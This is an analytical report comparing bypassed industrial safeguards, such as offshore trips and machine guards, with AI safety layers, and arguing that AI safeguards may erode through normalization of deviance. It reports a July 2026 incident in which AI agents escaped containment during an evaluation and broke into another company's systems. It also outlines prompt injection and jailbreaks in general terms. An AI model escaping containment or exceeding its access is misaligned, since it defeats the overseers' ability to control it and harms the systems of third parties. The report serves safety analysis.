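# What bypassed industrial safeguards suggest about the erosion of AI safety layers

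## Industrial safeguards and their AI counterparts

Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms hold materials that can burn, explode or poison people if they escape. Engineers protect these processes with safeguards, also called safety layers, which are devices, software and procedures meant to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong. Companies that offer AI models to the public have their own layers, including filters on what users may ask, models that decline some requests, and staff who look for misuse. The industrial layers are decades older, and people have sometimes switched them off, often because they were triggered without cause or held up production. Whether AI safeguards will be bypassed too depends partly on how similar the two sets of layers are in what they do, who can turn them off, and who bears the burden of false alarms.

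### Trips, alarms and detectors

The central industrial safeguard is the trip, an automatic action that stops a process or moves it to a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit. A safe state is one in which operators can leave the process without causing harm, such as a closed valve or a stopped pump. Every trip has a sensor that measures a value (such as pressure, level or temperature), a logic solver that compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that acts on the process. Engineers call this chain a safety instrumented function, or a loop.

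*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides from the equipment maker Honeywell, gives the example of a vessel that can withstand a pressure of 5 bar. An ordinary control system holds the pressure at 3 bar. An alarm sounds if the pressure reaches 3.5 bar, a trip closes a shut-off valve at 3.75 bar, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar. Electric power holds the shut-off valve open, so the valve closes if the power fails. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends this "fail-safe" arrangement in *Control systems*. HSE also expects that a trip will not reset itself unless the company can justify it, so in practice a person has to act before the process restarts.

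An alarm works differently because it doesn't close a valve itself. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator's response, which is not automated, as part of the alarm function. The operator is a weak part of this safeguard. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, operators fail to take the right action about 10% of the time, and about 1% at best. Goteti puts the failure rate for people under stress between 50% and 100%.

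Fire and gas detectors come later in the sequence. A trip measures conditions inside the pipe or vessel and acts to keep the contents there, whereas a gas detector checks the air outside for material that has already escaped, so its purpose is mitigation. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the process industry's standard for trips and related systems (IEC 61511), defines mitigation as action that reduces the consequences of a hazardous event, and gives the example of an emergency release of pressure once a fire or gas leak is confirmed (IEC, 2003). A detector may start such an action automatically or only raise an alarm.

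Safety layers multiply each other's effect. In Goteti's example, the control system fails once in ten years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in a hundred. If every rupture ignites, the explosion rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one in 100,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, so it breaks down when there is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Goteti gives the alarm no credit in his calculation because it runs in the same controller whose failure starts the accident.

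### Demands, hidden failures and the proof test

In engineering, a demand is an occasion when the process needs the trip to act. Most trips work in what HSE calls low demand mode, with no more than one demand a year. Between demands, both a working trip and a broken one do nothing. This is why the two ways a trip can fail have such different consequences.

If the pressure sensor drifts and reads too high, the trip fires although there is no hazard. Production stops, and everyone on the site knows about it within minutes. The standard classifies this spurious trip as a "safe failure" because the process ends up in a safe state. If the sensor instead drifts and reads too low, nothing happens. Self-checking electronics will catch some failures of this kind. The rest are dangerous undetected failures, which stay hidden until a real demand or a test exposes them.

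Designers can trade missed trips against spurious ones. With two sensors, letting either one trip the plant gives better protection but more spurious trips than requiring both to agree. A two-out-of-three vote ranks second on both of Goteti's lists, for safety and for keeping the process running. Anyone who sets the threshold of an AI filter faces a similar choice.

A proof test is a periodic test that reveals hidden failures so that staff can repair them. However, HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and that staff cannot test others in the usual way while the process is running.

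The interval between tests governs how far anyone can trust the trip. Call the rate of dangerous undetected failures λ and the time since the last test t. The probability that the device has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. It starts at zero just after a test and climbs in a straight line until the next one, at time T. Nobody knows when in that interval the demand will come, so engineers take the average height of the line, which is half its final height:

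average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

If a sensor has 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year and is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, so on average the sensor would fail on one demand in 200. The formula assumes the sensor is in service for the whole interval between tests, so any time on bypass raises the true probability.

IEC 61511 sorts loops into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* gives the average probability of failure as 0.1 to 0.01 for SIL 1, 0.01 to 0.001 for SIL 2, 0.001 to 0.0001 for SIL 3, and 0.0001 to 0.00001 for SIL 4. In IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the amended second edition of the standard's first part, SIL 1 is the lowest level to which the standard applies and SIL 4 is the highest.

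The sensor's figure of 0.005 falls within SIL 2, but the level that matters is that of the whole loop, and the probabilities of its parts add up. Goteti's slides combine this sensor with a logic solver at 0.0005 and a good valve at 0.005, for a total of 0.0105, which just misses SIL 2. The slides call this "almost" SIL 2 and go ahead with the design. With a cheaper valve that fails dangerously once in ten years, the total rises to 0.0555, nearly all of it from the valve, and the loop drops well into SIL 1. Testing the same cheap equipment monthly would bring the total below 0.005 and restore SIL 2. A plant can therefore improve protection with better hardware or more frequent testing, and can lose protection just by delaying tests.

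This arithmetic concerns random hardware failure, such as wear. The IEC distinguishes that from systematic failure, which comes from mistakes in design, software or procedure and occurs at a rate no one can calculate in advance. AI filters are software, so the formula's numbers do not apply to them, even where the ideas of a demand and a hidden failure do.

### Two meanings of "bypass"

In an industrial plant, people bypass a safeguard when they use their access to deliberately take it wholly or partly out of service. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, also calls this "impairing", "suppression" or "jumpering". There is often a good reason for it. Operators may need to bypass a pump's low-flow trip during start-up, and technicians may need to bypass a device to test or repair it. The institute also counts operating with a failed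 instrument as a bypass, even though nobody has switched the instrument off. *Principles for alarm systems design* uses narrower terms. An inhibit blocks the signal going into the shutdown logic but still lets the operator see the alarm, while an override blocks the signal going from the logic to a particular shutdown action.

This report uses "bypass" only in its industrial sense, as when a provider turns a filter down for a particular customer or a programmer disables the approval step on an AI agent. Writers on AI often use the word for a cleverly worded prompt that gets a harmful answer past the filters, but "jailbreak" is the better word for that. A jailbreak tricks a safeguard that is still switched on, and the person who does it is usually an outsider with no authority over the safeguard.

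### The AI layers, in the order a request meets them

The first layer is the account checks that providers run before the model receives any text. Providers may ask for more proof of identity or purpose where the risk is greater. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, mentions "a range of account trust signals" that the company is factoring into its safeguards. It also describes two verification programmes, one for defensive cybersecurity work and one for life-sciences research, that let organisations apply for access with fewer restrictions. Only the provider can waive account checks. When a check wrongly flags an honest customer, the customer has to wait, fill in forms or go without access, and the provider loses some business.

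The next layer is the input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model that scores requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it marks as harmful. It works much like a trip, with a measurement, a limit and an automatic action. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to these two models and on everything else they take in, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, the extraction of the model's internal reasoning and, for Opus 5.5 only, some work on building frontier language models. Users cannot switch these classifiers off, but Anthropic can, and it does so in part for some customers. Organisations that already use the older Opus 4.8 through the cyber programme can use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, though not yet Opus 5.5.

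A false positive first affects the user, who loses time and sometimes money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests in biology, reasoning extraction and frontier model development that its classifiers block before any output. It says that it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in these categories. It does not charge for requests blocked before any output in cybersecurity, where its statement implies that false positives are more common.

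If the classifier lets a request through, the model may still decline it. This is called a refusal, and it is a behaviour learned in training rather than a separate device. (Anthropic's billing rules also use the word for blocks by classifiers.) Refusals have no ordinary off switch. The provider can change them by retraining the model, and a business that builds a product on the model can shift them somewhat through its standing instructions. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. A needless refusal leaves the user without an answer, and it may leave less trace than a classifier's block because it looks like any other reply.

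Some checks act on the answer. Anthropic may stop a response midstream, and the user then pays for the input and the words already produced. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning end at the block. In the other categories, the system usually reruns the request on a less capable model (a fallback), tells the user, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user selects the stronger one again. This resembles a safety trip that someone has to reset by hand, except that the user can do it at once and without giving a reason. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, the classifier may well fire again.

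Turning off automatic switching between models does not bypass or weaken the classifier. If users turn it off, a flagged message is still blocked, and the conversation pauses until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. For developers using Anthropic's API, switching is off until they configure it, and a flagged request is returned with a reason for the stop.

Abuse monitoring works on a longer timescale. The provider reviews stored or live usage for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one group using many accounts. The provider can reduce or waive this monitoring. Under a zero data retention agreement, it keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, which removes much of the material for later review. False alarms burden the provider's reviewers first, then any customer whose account the reviewers wrongly restrict.

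AI agents are models connected to tools that let them run commands, change files or send messages. They bring a further safety layer, in which the software asks a person for permission before a risky step. Each needless prompt interrupts the user, who in many products can approve whole classes of action in advance or turn the prompts off, unless an employer has locked the setting. Like an alarm, the prompt depends on a human response, but a hazard continues if an operator ignores the alarm, whereas an agent waits if nobody answers its prompt.

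The last layer is suspension or shutdown. A provider can close an account, halt an agent or withdraw a model, and a company that runs agents on its own machines can stop them itself. Whoever has the authority to stop the system normally has the authority to restart it. During a mistaken shutdown, customers lose the service and the provider loses revenue.

Safety layers therefore differ in whether the people they inconvenience can also disable them. In a plant, the crew that loses production when a safeguard trips without cause can often disable it. Permission prompts for AI agents create almost exactly the same situation, because the user they interrupt can turn them off. Users blocked by a classifier can't turn it off, and can only put pressure on those who can by complaining, requesting exemptions or taking their business elsewhere. If AI safeguards erode the way industrial ones have, the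 erosion should appear first in permission prompts.

The pairings below match layers by function and do not imply that they fail in the same way.

| AI layer | Nearest industrial relative | Point of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Permissive interlock | Prevents an action until set conditions hold |
| Input classifier | Trip | Acts automatically when a measured value crosses a limit |
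| The model's own refusal | Inherently safer process design | Belongs to the process itself, with no device attached |
| Output classifier with fallback | Trip to a safe state | Stops the hazardous operation and leaves a reduced one |
| Abuse monitoring | Gas detector with an alarm | Finds what earlier layers let through |
| Agent permission prompt | Alarm with operator response | Works only as well as the person who answers |
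| Suspension or shutdown | Emergency shutdown | Stops the whole operation, at the highest cost |

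## What the industrial record shows about safeguards taken out of service

Reports on industrial disasters often describe safeguards that someone had switched off beforehand. These reports are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because they leave out plants where nothing happened. Inspections and surveys also cover sites that are running normally, so their findings are a better starting point.

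### Five platforms in the Gulf

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulates offshore oil and gas production in the United States. Its rules allow operators to take a safety device out of service only temporarily, and only for start-up, maintenance or testing. In 2025 it issued multiple citations for breaches of these rules, and its inspectors examined five production platforms in the Gulf, each run by a different company. BSEE (2025) published the results in June as Safety Alert 501.

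Companies had policies for tagging out-of-service devices and tracking bypasses, but staff did not adequately record them, either electronically or on paper. Several of the platforms' data historians, the software that stores readings, alarms and operators' actions over time, were not working. Multiple companies also had procedures that called for audits of how well staff followed the bypass rules, but the inspectors received no such audits.

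Operators commonly used a "maintenance bypass" because one setting covered start-up, maintenance and testing, and because it prevented spurious trips. An ordinary bypass switches off one chosen function of a device, while a maintenance bypass stops the device from triggering the safety system at all, whatever it measures and even if it breaks or loses power. BSEE gives the example of a pressure sensor that serves two trips, one for high pressure and one for low. Operators may need to bypass the low-pressure trip during start-up. If they use a maintenance bypass, they also lose the high-pressure trip, which some start-ups don't require them to bypass.

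Some platforms had "group bypass selectors", which take several devices out of service at once. These are useful for some operations, but operators had no preset list of the minimum bypasses needed for common tasks. In most cases, only the competence of the person in the control room limited how many devices were bypassed.

Operators left devices on sumps and emergency shutdown devices at the boat landing bypassed for extended periods, citing nuisance trips and alarms caused by waves and weather. One company allowed 12-hour bypasses after only a conversation with a control room operator and the platform's manager. Companies disagreed about what the rules meant by "maintenance", and several took it to include repair and troubleshooting.

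In the most serious finding, a platform was producing oil or gas with whole groups of its safety devices bypassed, and nobody knew. A project team had changed the safety system's control logic during construction, when the platform was shut down and the bypasses did no harm. Nobody reversed the changes before production resumed. BSEE describes the result as a bypass of the entire safety system.

Findings from five platforms can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole Gulf. The inspection was risk-based, not random, so it was more likely to find problems. The alert also refers to "several" and "some" platforms without giving counts. But a different company ran each platform, so one company's bad habits can't explain problems found on several of them. The alert mentions no accident, so a collection of disaster reports would have missed these bypasses.

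### How often people bypass safeguards

With control-system logs, researchers can count bypassed safeguards instead of relying on inspectors' impressions. *Inhibits and Overrides*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, used logs of operators' actions from a group of installations run by the oil company Statoil. It traced how the use of inhibits and overrides changed over time, which ones stayed on for long periods, which devices they affected most often, and when activity peaked. It also looked for redundant signals that operators had inhibited at the same time. Engineers install redundant sensors so that one can fail without loss of protection, but inhibiting both removes the backup too. The thesis calls inhibits and overrides "safety-impairing, but useful", which is fair because crews use them in the ordinary running of a plant.

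The largest surveys concern factory machines, where the typical safeguard is a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. Germany's accident insurers have studied how often workers bypass these devices, for instance by bridging or removing the switch. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed 940 people with a short questionnaire. About 65% of them were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists. Overall, respondents estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were bypassed, permanently or some of the time. The company safety specialists' estimate was significantly lower, but still close to a third.

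This was a survey of opinion, not a count of guards. The research team had considered a full count but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. Later accounts made the 37% figure sound firmer than it was. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, presents it as something the study had shown. A press release from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, also applies the figure to machines instead of protective devices.

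The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, 839 respondents put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 27.2%. On 17.2% of machines, workers bypassed the safeguard only for certain tasks and then restored it, while on the other 10% the bypass was permanent. The insurers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media advertisements, so people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

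The two surveys' figures of 37% and 27% aren't directly comparable, because the first concerned protective devices in metalworking and the second concerned machines in all industries. The closest match in the newer survey is wood and metal companies, where respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 39.6% of machines. That figure doesn't rule out an improvement, because a machine may have several guards and counts as bypassed if any one of them is. Among respondents, 57.3% thought that workers bypassed safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 18.5% thought the opposite. Respondents' estimate for the chemical industry, the sector closest to the process plants in BSEE's and Statoil's records, was 22.4% of machines.

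The two surveys gave similar results about which safeguards people bypass. In the newer one, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors with a switch. Only 14.9% said the same of light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. Respondents to the 2006 study also said that people bypassed light curtains and laser scanners relatively rarely.

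### Why safeguards go off and stay off

When Apfeld and colleagues asked why people bypassed guards, 43% of the answers concerned time: 22% mentioned working faster, 14% pressure of time or performance, and 7% higher output. Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a machine with a bypassed safeguard or an employee pointed one out, which provided detailed information on 202 machines. About a quarter of the operators said they gained faster work and higher output from the bypass, and a similar share said they could see the work better.

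False activation was not among the leading reasons in either set of answers. A guard door slows the work even when it functions perfectly. If the same is true of AI safeguards, users would still have a motive to switch off any check that takes time, even if providers eliminated false positives.

Spurious trips seem to play a larger part in process plants. Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), consultants at the safety firm DEKRA Insight, argue in *Functional Safety* that operators end up bypassing a trip that fires too often without cause. They give explosion suppressors as a fairly typical example. They draw on professional experience rather than a survey, but their account agrees with what operators told BSEE about waves and weather. They also argue that adding automatic trips makes a plant safer only up to a point, after which staff can't test them all properly and the interruptions lead people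 to bypass them.

In the case study *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, Deshpande, an engineer at Total, describes the company's oil refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. He blames a production-oriented culture and a lack of information for the difficulty of managing bypasses there. Operators could not easily tell which trips protected lives and which only kept the process steady, so the refinery built a database listing the safety trips and the harm each one prevented.

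Sometimes a machine's design leaves workers no alternative to bypassing a safeguard. In the German study, workers had bypassed safeguards on some machines for automatic running or for setting up, and roughly 30% to 40% of those machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard on. DGUV's respondents said people most often bypassed safeguards for troubleshooting, setting up and repair. All three tasks may require someone to watch the machine move, which a closed guard can prevent. Workers who can't repair a fault without bridging a switch will often bridge it.

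Bypassing a safeguard is also easy. The bypasses in the German study took an average of about 12 minutes, and around three quarters needed no specially made or purchased tool. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and 14% of the operators said that their employer expected it of them. These operators bypassed safeguards even though they risked injuring their own hands. The risk of harm should deter people even less when someone else would be hurt.

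Many safeguards then stay off. When workers on these machines had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it off during automatic running in more than two thirds of cases, although they could nearly always have restored it quickly. About 5% of the operators didn't know their machine had a bypassed safeguard. On the platform that BSEE found producing with its devices off, the bypass had a sound temporary purpose, but nobody removed it when that purpose ended. At Port Arthur, paper records made such lapses harder to catch because the control room operator, the shift supervisor and the operator outside could each hold a copy of the bypass form showing a different status.

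### What hours on bypass cost

The cost of a bypass follows from the trip's probability of failure on demand. While a trip is on bypass it is certain to fail. Call the share of the year spent on bypass f, and the trip's own probability of failure p. If a demand is equally likely to come at any hour, then:

overall probability of failure = f × 1 + (1 − f) × p

Suppose that p, the probability that a trip fails on demand while in service, is 0.005, or one demand in 200, which engineers call a 200-fold risk reduction. Suppose also that the crew bypasses the trip for 12 hours once a month, the length of bypass that one company in BSEE's inspection allowed after a conversation. The trip is then out of service for 144 of the year's 8,760 hours, so f, the fraction of time it is bypassed, is about 0.0164, or 1.6%. The overall probability of failure is f + (1 − f)p, which is 0.0164 + 0.0049, or about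 0.021. The trip now fails on roughly one demand in 47, so the risk reduction has fallen by more than three quarters, from 200-fold to about 47-fold.

The other cases below use the same formula. The 60-hour bypass is the longest the Port Arthur procedure allows before staff must seek further authorisation.

| Trip's own probability of failure | Time on bypass | Overall probability of failure | Risk reduction |
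|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None | 0.0050 | 200-fold |
| 0.005 | 60 hours, once a year | 0.0118 | 85-fold |
| 0.005 | 12 hours a month | 0.0214 | 47-fold |
| 0.005 | 12 hours a month, with an operator standing in who fails one time in ten | 0.0066 | 152-fold |
| 0.0005 | 12 hours a month | 0.0169 | 59-fold |

The last row shows that better hardware can't make up for time on bypass. A trip that is ten times as reliable would reduce the risk 2,000-fold if it were always on, but with the bypass hours included it reduces the risk only 59-fold. Even a trip that never failed would reach just 61-fold, because it gives no protection while it is bypassed.

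A compensating measure, meaning a temporary safeguard used during a bypass, restores most of the lost protection. The table assumes that an operator watches the process and fails to act one time in ten, which is HSE's figure for alarms. Deshpande describes such measures for a petrol tank whose overfill trip is bypassed. The operator confirms that the valves lead to the right tank, compares the rising level with the flow rate, and monitors the level throughout. Undocumented bypasses are dangerous partly because nobody arranges these checks for a trip they believe is working.

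The assumption that demands come evenly through the year is probably too optimistic. Vaudrey and de Salis point out that industrial accidents happen more often during start-up and shutdown than during steady operation. Start-up is also one of the main occasions for bypassing a trip, so demands may well be concentrated in the hours when the trip is off.

Crews rarely see the consequences of a bypass. If the trip is needed once in ten years, the chance that it is needed during a particular 12-hour bypass is 0.1 × 12 / 8,760, or about one in 7,300. A crew that bypassed it for 12 hours every month for 40 years would have a 94% chance of never needing it while it was off. Apfeld and colleagues write that people who have done something a thousand times without harm come to believe that it never causes harm. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the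 danger from the bypasses they found at 4.23 on average, while the machines' operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe. The inspectors may have exaggerated the danger, but even decades of uneventful bypasses would not prove that the operators were right.

### What accident records leave out

In the best-known cases, safeguards were out of service. At Bhopal in 1984, managers had shut down the refrigeration unit for the toxic liquid months before the liquid escaped. On the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, a manager had earlier told an electrician to disable a methane monitor so that a cutting machine could keep running.

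A list of accidents involving bypassed safeguards would look much the same whether bypasses were rare or common. *The CRIOP methodology step by step*, a guide from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that offshore installations have multiple safety devices, so a situation can become critical only if some of them fail to work as intended. Anyone who studies accidents at these installations will therefore always find failed safeguards.

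Accident records can make bypasses look much more common than they are. The trip with a 12-hour bypass each month is on bypass for only 1.6% of the year, but 77% of its failures on demand (0.0164 out of 0.0214) happen in that time. An investigator who saw only the resulting accidents would find the trip switched off in about three cases out of four, and might wrongly conclude that the crew hardly ever used it.

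Accident statistics may not record whether a safeguard was bypassed. When Apfeld and colleagues wrote, the German insurers had no code for it. Their statistics showed 277,633 accidents between 1996 and 2000 that happened while people were operating or controlling a machine, but did not identify which of these were due to bypassed safeguards. The 940 respondents attributed almost a quarter of all work accidents to bypasses, but this too was opinion. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the later survey, gives an estimate of roughly 10,000 injuries a year.

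The German study of 202 machines comes closer to a proper accident rate because machines could be included without having had an accident. There were 27 accidents and 13 near misses, and about 80% of the machines had had neither. According to the study, the bypass was not necessarily the only cause of the accidents. The study also had no matching group of machines with working safeguards, so it can't show how much the bypasses raised the risk. Its sample probably favours bypasses that an inspector can see, such as a missing switch, over changes hidden in software.

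DGUV's newer survey compares companies rather than machines. Where managers tolerated bypasses, the accident rate was 36.8%, against 17.9% where they did not. The rate appears to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by a bypass, so it counts companies with at least one such accident rather than accidents per machine. Tolerant companies also had more machines with bypassed safeguards (33% against 22.9%), which would produce more accidents even if each bypass were no more dangerous. In addition, the same person reported both the tolerance and the accidents, and someone who has been through an accident investigation is more likely to have learned that a manager knew about the bypass.

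Measuring how dangerous bypasses are would require recording every hour that safeguards spent on bypass, at plants with and without accidents, and counting how often the safeguards were needed during those hours. Logs like those from Statoil's installations could supply the hours. But the hours are lost for the platforms that BSEE inspected, where staff left bypasses unrecorded and several data historians did not work. No source here gives the number of plants that ran with bypassed safeguards and had no accident.

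## The view that AI safety layers will erode as industrial ones did

Some researchers expect AI companies to loosen their safeguards for much the same reasons that plant operators did. They usually start from the "normalization of deviance", a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal. They then judge the next departure against this new norm instead of the original rule.

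Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, describe how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. Engineers had found erosion on the booster rockets' rubber seals on 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill people. This classification restricted launches, but managers kept waiving the restriction because earlier flights had succeeded. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers warned that the seals might not work in freezing weather. Managers asked for evidence, but the engineers had too little test data to provide it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

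### How careful organisations drift

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that companies building AI are prone to the same process, no matter how capable their models become. They identify four mechanisms in the histories of Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for each in AI companies.

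Production pressure gives people a reason to cut the delays that safety work causes. It also shifts the burden of proof. NASA once expected engineers to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. In AI, where a safety evaluation can delay a release, the pressure comes from competition between a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China.

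False assurance from past success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When an AI model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, people may conclude that both the model and the tests are good. The next model is more capable, but its developers start from the standard that seemed sufficient last time.

Barkett and colleagues use Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling routine anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis. In AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and different incentives. As evidence that warnings fail to change decisions, the paper cites safety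 researchers who resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products first.

The fourth mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. AI companies likewise write, carry out and enforce most of the safety policies meant to constrain them.

The evidence that these mechanisms operate in AI is uneven. Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic", so there was little outside oversight to erode. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The escape shows that the containment was too weak, but not that people had weakened it.

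Proponents' most useful claim is that drift doesn't require anyone to break a rule. Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. An AI company could similarly approve a higher classifier threshold or a longer exemption through its proper review process. AI has no mature safety standard to compare such a decision with, so nobody would record it as a violation.

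### Why AI may not be an exception

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that disasters in very different industries share organisational causes, including haste, bad incentives, suppressed bad news and a habit of leaving operators to deal with risks that designers should have removed. Because these causes don't depend on the technology, they reject the objection that AI is too new for lessons from shuttles and reactors to apply. They see the same causes in AI companies, where safety reviews may lack the power to block a release and developers may ship trial versions that others come to rely on.

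Kroll and colleagues warn against delegating safety to filters and "guard models", because an accident can result from the interaction of parts that all work as intended. They don't predict that companies will remove their filters. Their paper therefore supports applying safety science to AI, but it doesn't establish that any particular layer will erode.

Kroll and colleagues also give an example which suggests that erosion is not inevitable. Large technology companies keep their online services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate, and accept that launches may have to wait when a service exceeds it. Leadership can often override the limit, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Software companies can therefore adopt safety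 engineering methods and stick to them. However, an outage costs the company money at once, so it has its own reasons to prevent one. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect that pressure will have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower case about AI agents in an essay quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Companies let agents take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax human oversight or skip it. In his view, they mistake a lack of successful attacks for proof that their systems are secure.

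This is a practitioner's observation, not a measure of how many companies have dropped oversight. But it suggests why past success is even less reassuring for AI agents than for a plant. An attacker can look for agents that nobody is supervising, whereas a pressure surge occurs regardless of whether a trip has been bypassed. A year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

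### The argument in three premises

The disasters above don't mainly concern people switching off a protective device. Getting from drifting organisations to weakened safety layers takes a further argument, which rests on three premises:

- The cost of a safeguard is frequent and visible.
- Its benefit is rare and invisible, because it consists of accidents that don't happen.
- The people who bear the cost can often reduce the safeguard.

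Suppose a safeguard gives a false alarm once a week and prevents a real accident once every ten years. Someone who works with it for three years will experience about 156 false alarms and has roughly a one in four chance of seeing it prevent an accident. If they can turn it off, experience will give them many reasons to do so and probably none to leave it on. Over time, people will weaken such safeguards more often than they restore them, unless an accident happens or an independent authority intervenes.

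People may weaken a safeguard because it has worked. Sedlar and colleagues describe a cycle, proposed by the organisational researcher Heimann, in which organisations begin with cautious limits and so have few accidents. Their attention then turns to the cost of precautions that seem unnecessary, and they relax the limits until something fails. According to several papers in their review, a new protective measure may also encourage people to skip older ones because they feel safer. An AI company that installs a better classifier might likewise decide that its agents no longer need to ask permission.

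The premises fit some AI layers better than others. All three hold for agents' permission prompts. The third holds only partly for classifiers, because the users they block can complain or leave but can't turn them off. A classifier's benefit is also easier to see than that of an industrial trip, because the provider can count the harmful requests the classifier blocks, although it can't tell how many would have led to real harm.

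### Six predictions

If the argument is right, AI safeguards should change in six ways. None of these writers lists the predictions in this form, but they follow from the premises and have precedents in the industrial cases.

1. Companies and users will narrow or remove the layers that fire falsely before they touch the others. False alarms are the most visible cost of a safeguard, and they also teach people to ignore it. Sedlar and colleagues cite research on railways where drivers spend some whole journeys under caution signals and have come to discount them.

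2. Exemptions from filters and monitoring will widen, and will outlast the reasons for them. Each exempt customer who causes no visible harm makes the next exemption easier to grant. NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's seals followed this pattern.

3. Overrides will become routine, and people will stop recording them. Writing a record takes time on every occasion, but it pays off only if someone later needs to investigate. The informal workarounds at Three Mile Island are an example.

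4. Changes that people make for other reasons will disable safeguards without anyone noticing. This requires no motive, only a safeguard whose failure stays hidden until someone needs it. Kroll and colleagues report that engineers at Chernobyl made seemingly minor changes to parts of the reactor's control rods and kept inadequate records of them. On the offshore platform that US inspectors found producing with its safety devices bypassed, the cause was also a forgotten change.

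5. Pressure to restart will shorten shutdowns. During a shutdown, the lost output is obvious every hour, while the danger that justified stopping becomes less vivid. According to Kroll and colleagues, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner. The submarine was later lost.

6. Companies will relax safeguards in response to competition rather than to new evidence about safety. Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft after Airbus announced a competing model. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of AI companies' policy changes with competitors' moves and new safety findings, to help separate drift from learning.

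Some of these outcomes would be stronger evidence of erosion than others. The first two predictions could come true even if companies were managing their safeguards well, since a company might narrow a classifier because it was blocking harmless requests, or exempt a customer who is trustworthy. An override that nobody recorded or a safeguard that nobody knew was off would be much harder to reconcile with good management. Relaxing a safeguard just after a competitor's release would also look suspicious, though the company might have had new safety evidence at the same time.

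### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

Barkett and colleagues say they chose their three cases for the quality of the records. Those records exist because each case ended in a disaster that public bodies investigated. Like the accident reports on industrial plants, the records leave out organisations that drifted just as far and then corrected themselves or came to no harm. Three disasters therefore can't show how often production pressure weakens safeguards, or how often weakened safeguards lead to disaster.

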